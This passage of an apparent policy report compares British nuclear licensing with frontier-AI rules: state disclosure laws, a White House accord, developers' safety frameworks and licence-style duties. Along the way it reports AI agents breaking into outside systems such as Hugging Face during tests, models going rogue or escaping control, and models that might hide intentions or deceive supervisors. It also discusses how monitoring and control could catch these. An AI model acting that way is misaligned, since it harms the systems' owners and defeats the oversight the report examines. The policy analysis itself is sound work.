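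Unlike British nuclear site licensing, the December bills would not require a company to earn a licence before it can do any of the work. MONITOR would require permission to release a model, whereas the Blumenthal-Hawley framework of 2023 would have licensed the company.

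## The case for disclosure and audits without a licence

A government can regulate frontier AI developers without licensing them. It can require them to publish their safety policies, report accidents and admit auditors, and it can punish them for lying or for breaking their own rules. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind, and six large companies have made similar promises to the White House.

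Supporters of this approach can accept that frontier AI might cause a catastrophe. They mainly doubt that a regulator could tell which models to refuse.

### The argument for learning first

ONR can compare a reactor with decades of good practice, but an AI regulator would have no equivalent. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) wrote in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that researchers did not agree on how to measure dangerous properties in a model, or on which properties should cause alarm. Several developers have since disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during tests. The danger is now better documented, but nobody has used that evidence to set an agreed standard that a model must meet.

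Without a good test, most refusals could be mistakes. Suppose ten in every thousand new models are dangerous, and the regulator's test catches eight of the ten but fails one safe model in ten. Out of a thousand applications, the regulator would rightly refuse eight and wrongly refuse 99. With a better test that failed only one safe model in a hundred, it would wrongly refuse about ten. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever dangerous models are rare and the test is crude.

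Wrongly refusing a licence harms the public as well as the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier models to be especially good at defence, including protecting critical infrastructure from attackers who use AI. If so, blocking a safe model could leave power grids and water systems more exposed to attack. Such losses are also easy to overlook, because regulators are blamed for approving harmful models but rarely for refusing useful ones.

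Disclosure could improve the tests before anyone has to rely on them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report: a government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work, but one that waits may leave people unprotected. They see mandatory disclosure as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. AI rules date quickly. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said events had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier congressional task force (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

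This argument assumes that small failures will come before an irreversible one. The incidents of 2026 partly support this, because models got into other people's systems and developers learned about the problem without a catastrophe. But an especially capable model might hide its intentions until it could do serious damage, and a single stolen or published model might be enough to cause irreversible harm. Someone who expects such a failure has much less reason to wait for better evidence.

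*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, makes a more general case for caution. It compares disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and finds that all four raise the same practical questions about which agency should be in charge, how to stop the rules from spreading to ordinary software, and which standards to choose where experts have not reached a consensus. It favours adverse-event reporting and third-party audits under government oversight, which would let officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without first building a large expert agency. A licensing authority has to settle these questions before it can make its first decision. A disclosure law can start with rough answers, because a mistake in its scope or standards usually creates extra paperwork for a company but does not keep a product off the market.

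### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose "entity-based regulation", which applies to large AI developers as organisations rather than to individual models or particular uses of AI. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

Ball and Ramakrishnan chose a spending threshold because they think technical thresholds go out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That month OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. o1's performance improved with the computing power it used for each answer, which a training threshold does not count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and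 coding, and they think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

Even counting training computation is difficult, because a regulator would have to decide whether to include failed runs, or the computing power that one model uses to generate training data for another. A law could name dangerous capabilities instead, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

Some risks come from a developer's conduct or from a combination of models, rather than from any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that fails to protect a powerful algorithm from foreign spies, or fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm, whereas a batch of medicine does not normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.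 Two models may also be more dangerous together than apart, if one is a capable agent and the other can give instructions for making a biological weapon.

Much of this resembles nuclear inspection, because ONR also assesses the organisation. One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples is a developer that secretly abolishes an internal safety body. At a British nuclear site, ONR could halt such a reorganisation under licence condition 36.

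Entity-based regulation does not in itself include that kind of power. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer might report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and disclose major decisions that could make its systems much more capable or dangerous. This avoids arguments about what counts as a "new" model. It would also identify many of the moments at which ONR might want a hold point, but the developer would only have to disclose what it was doing and could then carry on.

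They describe a range of options, from disclosure to site-specific operating licences and continuous inspection on the nuclear model, and say they might disagree with each other about how far regulation should go. They do not rule out giving the government more power. Entity-based regulation is therefore an argument about whom to regulate, and a supporter of licensing could accept nearly all of it.

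The main weakness of this approach is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They are less worried that a large developer would split itself into small companies to escape the law. They argue that courts and regulators already deal with this kind of evasion in banking and labour law, and that few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

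### Certification by private bodies

Dean Ball proposed a more specific alternative to a government regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify that developers met a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from tort lawsuits, in which victims claim compensation, over harm caused by customers' misuse of their models.

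Several private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly and doubts that anyone yet knows the best method, so he wants different methods tried at the same time. The plan includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to attract companies, which is a real risk because a company that can choose its certifier has a reason to choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks shopped around among credit rating agencies for favourable ratings on mortgage securities.

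The reward for joining is protection from lawsuits, so its value also depends on how much developers fear being sued. It would be worth least in the cases where Shavell thought liability worked badly. The protection might not cover a case in which a model attacked another company on its own initiative, because no customer would have misused the model.

Legislators have taken up parts of the idea. The July FRONTIER bill provides for independent verification organisations, and Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system (DLA Piper, 2026). The federal bill would require large developers to use these organisations, whereas Ball's scheme is voluntary.

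### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, was the first of the three state laws to take effect, on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

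A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it at least once a year. By the day it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months unless it proposes another reasonable schedule.

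The law exempts incident reports and the internal-use summaries from public records requests, and developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. Staff who work on critical safety risks have legal protection if they report a serious danger to the authorities, so officials can get information without the company's cooperation.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will take effect on 1 January 2027. The version of RAISE that the legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then agreed on amendments that brought it closer to the California law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum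 penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
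| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York has gone furthest towards creating a specialist regulator. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will implement the law. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and pay towards its costs, according to BillTrack50.

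Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, and the developer must give the auditor all the materials needed for the audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the audit concerns compliance and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports the 72-hour deadline, but it describes the bill before the governor signed it.

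It is too early to say whether any of this has made AI safer. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published their report in November 2026, just over a year after California passed SB 53, to guide officials in applying such laws rather than to measure the results. They credit SB 53 with inspiring the other two states and call it a critical first step. They also say California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic and at the California office that receives the incident reports. Ball, who advised on the report, now works at OpenAI.

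The state's definition of an incident helps explain their concern about reporting. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines with the same casualty and damage thresholds as the July FRONTIER bill. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it undermines the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any reported deaths or injuries, so it is unclear whether the law would have required a report. A regulator would want to learn from such near misses. The first annual summary of reported incidents is not due until January 2027.

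### The federal accord

The federal government has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: a company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outsider to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all three.

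Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

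The administration has since put some pressure on the companies. In October a federal task force told them to report incidents of models going rogue, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In early December the six companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls, all by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

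The deadlines are in an awkward order, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards the auditor will presumably check. Under the accord, auditors report to the company's board, so they could find a serious problem without anyone in government hearing about it. ONR, by contrast, receives the records of a nuclear licensee's safety committee.

### Whether disclosure can stop a dangerous model

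Supporters of licensing reply that disclosing a risk does not reduce it. According to Duball, Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said after the accord that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harms of AI. Pascal did not specifically ask for a licence, but the criticism applies to any system that lets a company report a danger and then carry on.

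Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can review incident reports and pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The attorney general can sue a developer that files a late report, makes a misleading statement or violates its own framework. The law gives neither office the power to delay a release or halt a training run. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than the average daily revenue of a company that barely qualifies as large.

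A developer's own promises give the state a little more leverage. Suppose a developer's framework commits it not to release a certain kind of model until outside experts have tested the safeguards. SB 53 makes it unlawful to break that commitment, so the developer has in effect created its own hold point. This resembles ONR's derived powers, but ONR can back those with a binding direction, whereas California can only seek a penalty after the breach. The developer can also weaken the commitment without anyone's agreement if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

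The Illinois audits do not fill this gap either. They check whether a company has followed its framework, and a company could pass by following a weak one. British licence conditions avoid this problem by requiring a licensee's arrangements to be adequate. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to a list of subjects but sets no standard for how good the approach must be.

Disclosure can still have indirect effects. A published test result may worry customers, investors or insurers, and a false statement may help a plaintiff in court. Disclosure can also alert officials with other powers, such as the export controls the federal government used against Anthropic's Fable model. But these effects depend on someone choosing to act in time. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking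 outside systems. A law that brought those warnings to a regulator might have helped, though under SB 53 the regulator could not have ordered OpenAI to stop.

A legislature could fix part of this without creating a licence by keeping the disclosure rules and adding an emergency power to halt a model, as the revised FRONTIER bill in Congress would. That would probably be enough for a danger that develops slowly on a company's own servers. It would be much less useful against a developer about to publish a model's weights, because the regulator might not act before the release, and only a requirement to get consent first would make the developer wait.

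New York may take a smaller step. According to the New York State Senate (2026), Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill in May that would make the state's new AI office set minimum standards for safety frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". Developers would still not need permission to release a model, but the state could tell them their own rules were not good enough.

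## Whether developers or the government should write the safety rules

Any law on frontier AI has to settle who writes the detailed rules. The government can write them itself, as prescriptive rules that state exactly what a developer must do, or it can set goals and leave each developer to choose how to meet them. Most British nuclear licence conditions are goal-setting rules of this second kind.

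Nuclear operators have run similar reactors for decades, so a rule about testing pumps can stay useful for a long time. Rules about AI may become outdated within months. For example, a computer security rule that looked strict in July 2026 could have been too weak by September. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in the company's safety framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. The company now believed that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

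Suppose officials take L months to turn current best practice into a binding rule, and the practice stays sound for M months from when they start. If they begin writing a replacement as soon as each rule takes effect, each rule stays in force for L months. When M is between L and 2L, the rule is sound for a fraction (M − L)/L of that time. If the rule takes a year to write and the practice stays sound for 18 months, the rule is sound half the time. If the practice stays sound for only a year, the rule is out of date on the day it takes effect. Rules that do not depend on what the latest model can do, such as a deadline for reporting incidents or a duty to name a responsible executive, age more slowly.

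Developers can rewrite their own rules much faster than the government can. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was the fifth version of the company's safety framework in under five months. But a company that can revise its rules this quickly can also weaken them within weeks.

### One hazard written two ways

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a frontier model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. A prescriptive rule against such theft might require a developer to encrypt the weights, have two named employees approve any copy, and let no more than 50 gigabytes of data a day leave the servers that hold them. A British-style goal-setting condition might instead read: "The licensee shall make and implement adequate arrangements to prevent the theft or unauthorised copying of model weights." Both examples are invented.

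OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation comes close to the goal-setting version. It would have companies "implement cybersecurity and insider-threat protections to secure unreleased model weights". However, it omits the word "adequate", so a company with weak protections could argue that it had complied.

The prescriptive rule works less well as attackers improve. If the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, a thief who stays under the daily limit needs 40 days to steal them all, which gives the security staff a fair chance of noticing. But the thief could compress the weights before taking them, for example by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, which usually reduces a model's accuracy only slightly. The theft would then take ten days, so the staff would have a quarter of the time to notice it, even though the developer was still obeying the rule. Under the arrangements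 duty, the developer would have to respond, because arrangements that were adequate last year might not be adequate now.

The argument for the prescriptive rule is stronger when a developer is careless. An inspector can check encryption settings and traffic logs fairly quickly, and even a company that gives security no thought has a list to follow. Under the arrangements duty, the same company might copy a rival's security plan and never carry it out. That would be a breach, but a thief might exploit it before the regulator discovered it.

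The prescriptive rule is easier to apply in court. If the logs show that 60 gigabytes left the servers in a day, the company broke the rule. Under the arrangements duty, experts might disagree about what counted as adequate at the time of the theft. The theft itself would not prove that security was inadequate, because a skilled attacker can sometimes beat good security. British health and safety law partly eases this kind of problem for prosecutors by requiring a defendant accused of failing to do what was reasonably practicable to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

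Nuclear licensing also reduces the problem by having the licensee write precise rules for itself, as it does with maintenance schedules. ONR's *LC 23* (2024), an inspection guide to the condition on operating rules, says each rule should make it "absolutely clear whether a breach has occurred". An AI developer's arrangements could likewise include the 50-gigabyte limit. If the regulator approved that limit, a court would only have to decide whether the company had exceeded it. Once thieves learned to compress weights, the company could propose a 10-gigabyte limit and the regulator could approve it without new legislation. A court would still have to judge adequacy if the company had chosen a lax limit and the regulator had never looked at it.

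A licence could reasonably combine rules written by the government with rules written by the developer. Encryption and two-person approval are unlikely to become bad ideas, so the licence could require them outright and leave the rest of weight security to the developer's arrangements.

### When goals suit and when rules suit

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to make this choice separately for each requirement. Its "principles" are roughly what nuclear regulators call goals, and it treats principles and rules as two ends of a spectrum. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, and a limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule.

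Specific rules suit a risk when people understand it well and know which behaviour would reduce it. The case for such rules is stronger if companies badly need legal certainty. Principles suit a risk that is changing or poorly understood, because a regulator can set the goal before anyone knows the best way to reach it. Someone then has to decide case by case whether a company has met the goal, which usually makes principles more expensive to enforce.

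It is harder to say which approach suits companies whose interests differ from the public's. Such companies may interpret a principle in their own favour, but they may also game a specific rule. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. They conclude that developers' incentives are a reason for close supervision under either approach.

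They applied their questions to nine safety practices that the British government had listed before its 2023 AI summit. They thought the government could already be quite specific about what developers must report, how outsiders can report ordinary software flaws, and how to label AI-generated material. They thought requirements on safety frameworks, dangerous-capability tests, safety research, misuse and training data should stay general for now. For capability tests, for instance, they found no settled best practice, and noted that a developer's own staff usually know best how to bring out everything its model can do.

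Protecting model weights from theft is arguably a middle case between rules that developers should write and rules that the government should write. Attacks on AI systems are changing, and good security depends heavily on the details of a company's computers, which favors the developer. But national security agencies have long experience of stopping foreign spies, which many AI companies lack. Weight theft is therefore one of the few AI hazards that the government may understand better than the developer, and one of the better candidates for government-written rules.

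Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin mainly with principles and supervise developers closely, perhaps by stationing officials permanently in their offices. They say the requirements should become more specific as good practice emerges and regulators gain expertise. American nuclear regulation started with detailed rules and has moved the other way, because those rules did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and many people considered them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that the US military developed nuclear technology first, so the early regulators knew more than the industry did, whereas AI companies know more than their regulators.

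Their advice rests on seven stated assumptions. Four are that risks are changing and poorly understood, that safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators lack expertise and information. Two more are that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest and that developers are rich enough to cope with uncertain rules. The remaining assumption, which is the most doubtful, is that a regulator can judge a company's safety practices more easily than it can write detailed rules. If any of the seven is wrong, they say, stricter rules might be better, such as a list of forbidden capabilities or a cap on the computing power used in training.

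A government following this advice would need a law that lets the regulator tighten requirements over time, as ONR can by varying licence conditions. Otherwise the legislature might pass general principles and never revise them.

### Safety frameworks as draft arrangements

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first safety framework by an AI developer in September 2023, and that 11 other companies had followed by early 2026. These frameworks resemble a nuclear licensee's arrangements because each company writes its own.

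ONR's guide on operating rules tells inspectors to look for procedures that cover everything in the licence condition, use consistent terms and are signed by a suitable senior manager. A licensee should tie each limit to the danger it guards against and express it as something staff can measure. The instructions should also state who checks the limit, how often, what counts as a pass and what records to keep.

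Parts of Anthropic's policy are fairly precise. For example, the company's models would cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause.

The safeguards are less precise. For the most serious hazards, the policy recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that neither misuse nor weight theft will make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow such recommendations alone. In its own plans, the company promises to maintain or improve its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, and lists further work for more advanced models. A nuclear licensee could not meet a licence condition by making a recommendation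 to the whole industry.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, links safeguards to two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. This resembles the nuclear practice of grading work by hazard. But OpenAI describes the levels mainly in words, assigns models to them itself and decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. Astra was the first model it rated Critical. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already rewriting the framework as the model neared that level. A nuclear licensee close to an approved limit could not change that limit without ONR's agreement, even to improve it.

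OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened their commitments at times. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any change. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security rules shortly before they took effect, so that they no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights.

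Anthropic made its largest change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development or deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It also moved a demanding security standard, designed to stop foreign states from stealing model weights, into its recommendations for the industry. One executive said it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saw this as essentially giving up on hard commitments.

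Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to see some merit in it. The old policy had an escape clause in case competitors did not match Anthropic's safeguards, so the promise to pause was weaker than it looked. It also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports, which also cover some models it uses only internally, and a public roadmap of safety goals. But Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress, decides what to redact, and must get outside review only in narrow circumstances.

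The company has since met at least one of those goals almost three months early. In October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). But it has continued to change its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for both automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons.

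Some practices became stricter in the second half of 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models, which Constantin estimated required about 20% extra computing. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier.

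Competition seems to have driven much of the loosening, while accidents and alarming test results prompted much of the tightening. Both are poor substitutes for a regulator, because a company under commercial pressure is likely to relax its rules just when they start to hold it back. Anthropic's policy says that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and which arguments are adequate. This is close to what ONR does for nuclear sites.

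### The European compromise

The European Union already combines legal goals with documents that developers write. Its AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce the largest risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The act presumes that these duties apply to any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

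The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Under its chapter on safety and security, a developer writes its own framework and gives it to the EU's AI Office. The framework must define risk levels by what models can do and explain which levels the developer will accept. When the developer releases a model, it must also submit a report justifying the release.

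The code takes a similarly mixed approach to weight theft. A developer states which kinds of attacker its security should be able to stop. The code lists protective measures, and a developer that omits one must use another that achieves the same objective. A company can therefore adopt a better defence without waiting for a new edition of the code, but it must explain its choice. The rules on incident reporting are more prescriptive. A developer must send its first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights.

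Companies must comply with the Act, but signing the code is voluntary. A company that does not sign, such as Meta, must show that it meets its duties by other adequate means. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and can restrict or recall a model. The EU therefore has some of the legal backing that ONR has. The main difference is that a developer can release a model once it has submitted its report, without waiting for consent.

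A company can also keep its legal documents separate from its public promises. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework to meet its statutory duties. Anthropic can therefore loosen its better-known policy without necessarily changing its obligations to a regulator.

### The case for government standards

Many campaigners think developers already have too much say. Twenty organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate on 16 September 2026, asking for a law under which the government, "not AI companies", would set binding safety standards. The signatories of the letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

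Their argument is mainly about trust. They wrote that companies had released products that endangered users and had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Neither the public nor legislators could tell whether companies were keeping their own promises, because each company chose what to disclose. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before both internal and external use. The record of loosened commitments supports them on at least one point, that a promise gives the public little protection if a company can withdraw it on its own.

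The letter does not say how detailed the government's standards should be. ARI's blueprint for legislation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, is clearer, and is closer to nuclear licensing than the letter might suggest. Under it, each developer would still write its own safety framework, but the federal government would set the minimum standard for every framework. Developers could advise on that standard but not write it, because "input is different from authorship". Regulators could draw on the best existing practice and still require more.

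ARI also distinguishes between checking whether a developer has followed its framework (compliance) and checking whether the framework is good enough (adequacy). The government could eventually share compliance checks with approved private bodies, but it would never hand over adequacy checks. Regulators could change the technical requirements as safety science improved, but could not accept a smaller margin of safety. This limit would have made it hard for a developer to weaken its security standard because its competitors had weaker ones.

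OpenAI also accepts that democratic governments should ultimately decide the rules. Its blueprint would have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could only recommend safeguards. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. In a provision-by-provision markup, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology noted that the blueprint's annual audits would test a company against its own framework. There are also no agreed methods for measuring several of the most important dangers, including loss of control. Khan contrasted the plan with one that Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed its tests.

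| | British nuclear licence | EU Code of Practice | OpenAI blueprint | ARI blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detailed procedures | Licensee | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who judges whether they are good enough | ONR | EU AI Office | CAISI, but only as advice | Federal government |
| Whether the company can weaken them alone | Not the parts ONR has approved | Yes, but it must send the AI Office the new version | The blueprint sets no limit | Not below the federal minimum |
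| Whether the government can block an activity or model | Yes | Yes, by order of the Commission | No | Yes, by emergency order, subject to court review |

All four systems let the company write the detailed procedures. The disagreement is about who decides whether those procedures are good enough, and whether the company can later weaken them without permission. A supporter of the coalition letter could accept developer-written procedures if the government kept control of both decisions.

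Some proposals include firm limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include "speed limits" that would stop AI systems from taking over all the work of improving their successors. A company racing its rivals would find it hard to set such a limit for itself, even if it understood the technology well.

If the government wrote the rules, companies would still influence them, because officials would depend on the companies for much of their information. In the markup of the OpenAI blueprint, Khan warned that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. American agencies normally have to publish proposed binding rules, invite comments and give reasons for the final version. This process makes influence easier to see, but it also slows the agency down and so increases L.

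### Judging adequacy without decades of practice

The answer to the coalition from nuclear licensing is that letting a company write its own safety rules does little harm if an independent regulator judges them and can reject them. ONR has many standards to judge those rules against. In its guide, ONR tells inspectors to treat a set of shared standards from western European nuclear regulators as good practice for civil reactors. Those standards draw on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

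An AI regulator would have nothing of equal authority. Anthropic concedes that one party's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". OpenAI calls safety cases a "north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. If developers cannot agree on what makes a good safety argument, a regulator that rejects one may seem arbitrary.

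The British state had designed and run the country's first reactors, so when nuclear licensing began it could supply people who understood them, even though inspectors did not yet have decades of commercial practice to draw on. An AI regulator would start without either that practice or a similar source of expertise.

The regulator could still compare developers with each other. If one company limits how fast data can leave its servers and another does not, the regulator can ask the second company to explain why. Because it would see confidential details that rivals do not share with each other, it could spread a good safeguard through the industry in months. This works less well if every company has the same blind spot, or if competition has lowered standards everywhere. ARI's plan accounts for these cases by letting the government demand more than any company currently does.

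The regulator could also borrow from other fields. Aviation has well-tested ways to investigate accidents, and banks and intelligence agencies know a lot about vetting staff and limiting access to secrets. The regulator could use that experience now to judge a developer's protections against the theft of model weights. It would have much less experience to draw on when judging a developer's claim that its model would not deceive the people supervising it. An inspector could check that the developer had run sensible tests and had not hidden bad results, but might be unable to tell whether a good result meant that the model was safe.

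In such cases, the regulator could refuse permission until the developer produced better evidence. That is cautious, but it is fair only if the developer can find out what evidence would be enough. ONR's guides help nuclear licensees find this out, and they are easier to change than law. ONR issued its current guide on operating rules in May 2024 and scheduled the next major review for May 2027. An AI regulator would have to revise its guidance every few months, because on a three-year timetable it would be judging new models by standards written for models several generations older.

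## Which nuclear licence duties an AI company could take on as they stand

Many duties in a British nuclear site licence concern the company more than the reactor. Nine of the 36 conditions cover incidents, training, competent staff, emergencies, the safety committee, safety cases, periodic review, management systems and organisational change, and none of the nine mentions radiation or a reactor. An AI developer could start complying with most of their text now, though some phrases, such as "on the site", would need changing.

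Judging how well a developer had complied with these duties would be harder than copying them into an AI licence. To assess staff training, for example, an inspector needs some idea of what a well-trained person can do.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes the counterpart to condition 14 in the table below. The other counterparts are illustrative and do not come from a published proposal.

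| Nuclear duty | AI counterpart | Nearest thing developers do now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record, investigate and report incidents (7) | Do the same for escapes from test systems, thefts of weights and failures of monitoring | Report some serious incidents under state law; OpenAI brought in outside investigators after the Hugging Face break-in | Reporting of near misses that hurt nobody |
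| Train staff and use only competent people (10, 12) | Name the people who may start a large training run or switch off a monitor, and test their competence | Employ specialist safety and testing teams | An agreed standard of competence |
| Plan for emergencies and rehearse (11) | Practise shutting down a model and responding to a theft of weights | Block users or withdraw models that run on the company's servers | Rehearsals that a regulator can require |
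| Consult a safety committee (13) | Consult one on major training, internal-use and release decisions | Have board committees and internal advisory groups | Minutes that go to a regulator |
| Produce safety cases (14) | Argue from evidence that each model is safe enough for a stated use | Publish test results and, at Anthropic, Risk Reports | A regulator that must accept the argument before work continues |
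| Review safety cases periodically (15) | Review them after a set time or a set gain in capability | Review safety frameworks every year under California law | A duty to review the argument for each model |
| Run management systems that give safety due priority (17) | Do the same across research, security and product teams | Follow safety frameworks | Outside approval of the parts that matter most |
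| Keep enough people and money, and control reorganisations (36) | Grade changes to safety teams by the harm they could do | Reorganise as the company sees fit | A regulator's power to halt a change |

### Incidents and emergencies

Condition 7 covers incidents that other conditions require the licensee to report, any that ONR specifies, and any others the licensee considers it necessary to report. An incident can qualify without anyone being hurt. An AI regulator with ONR's power to specify incidents could require a developer to report any case in which a model gets into a computer without permission. The Hugging Face break-in would then clearly have been reportable, which is uncertain under California's law.

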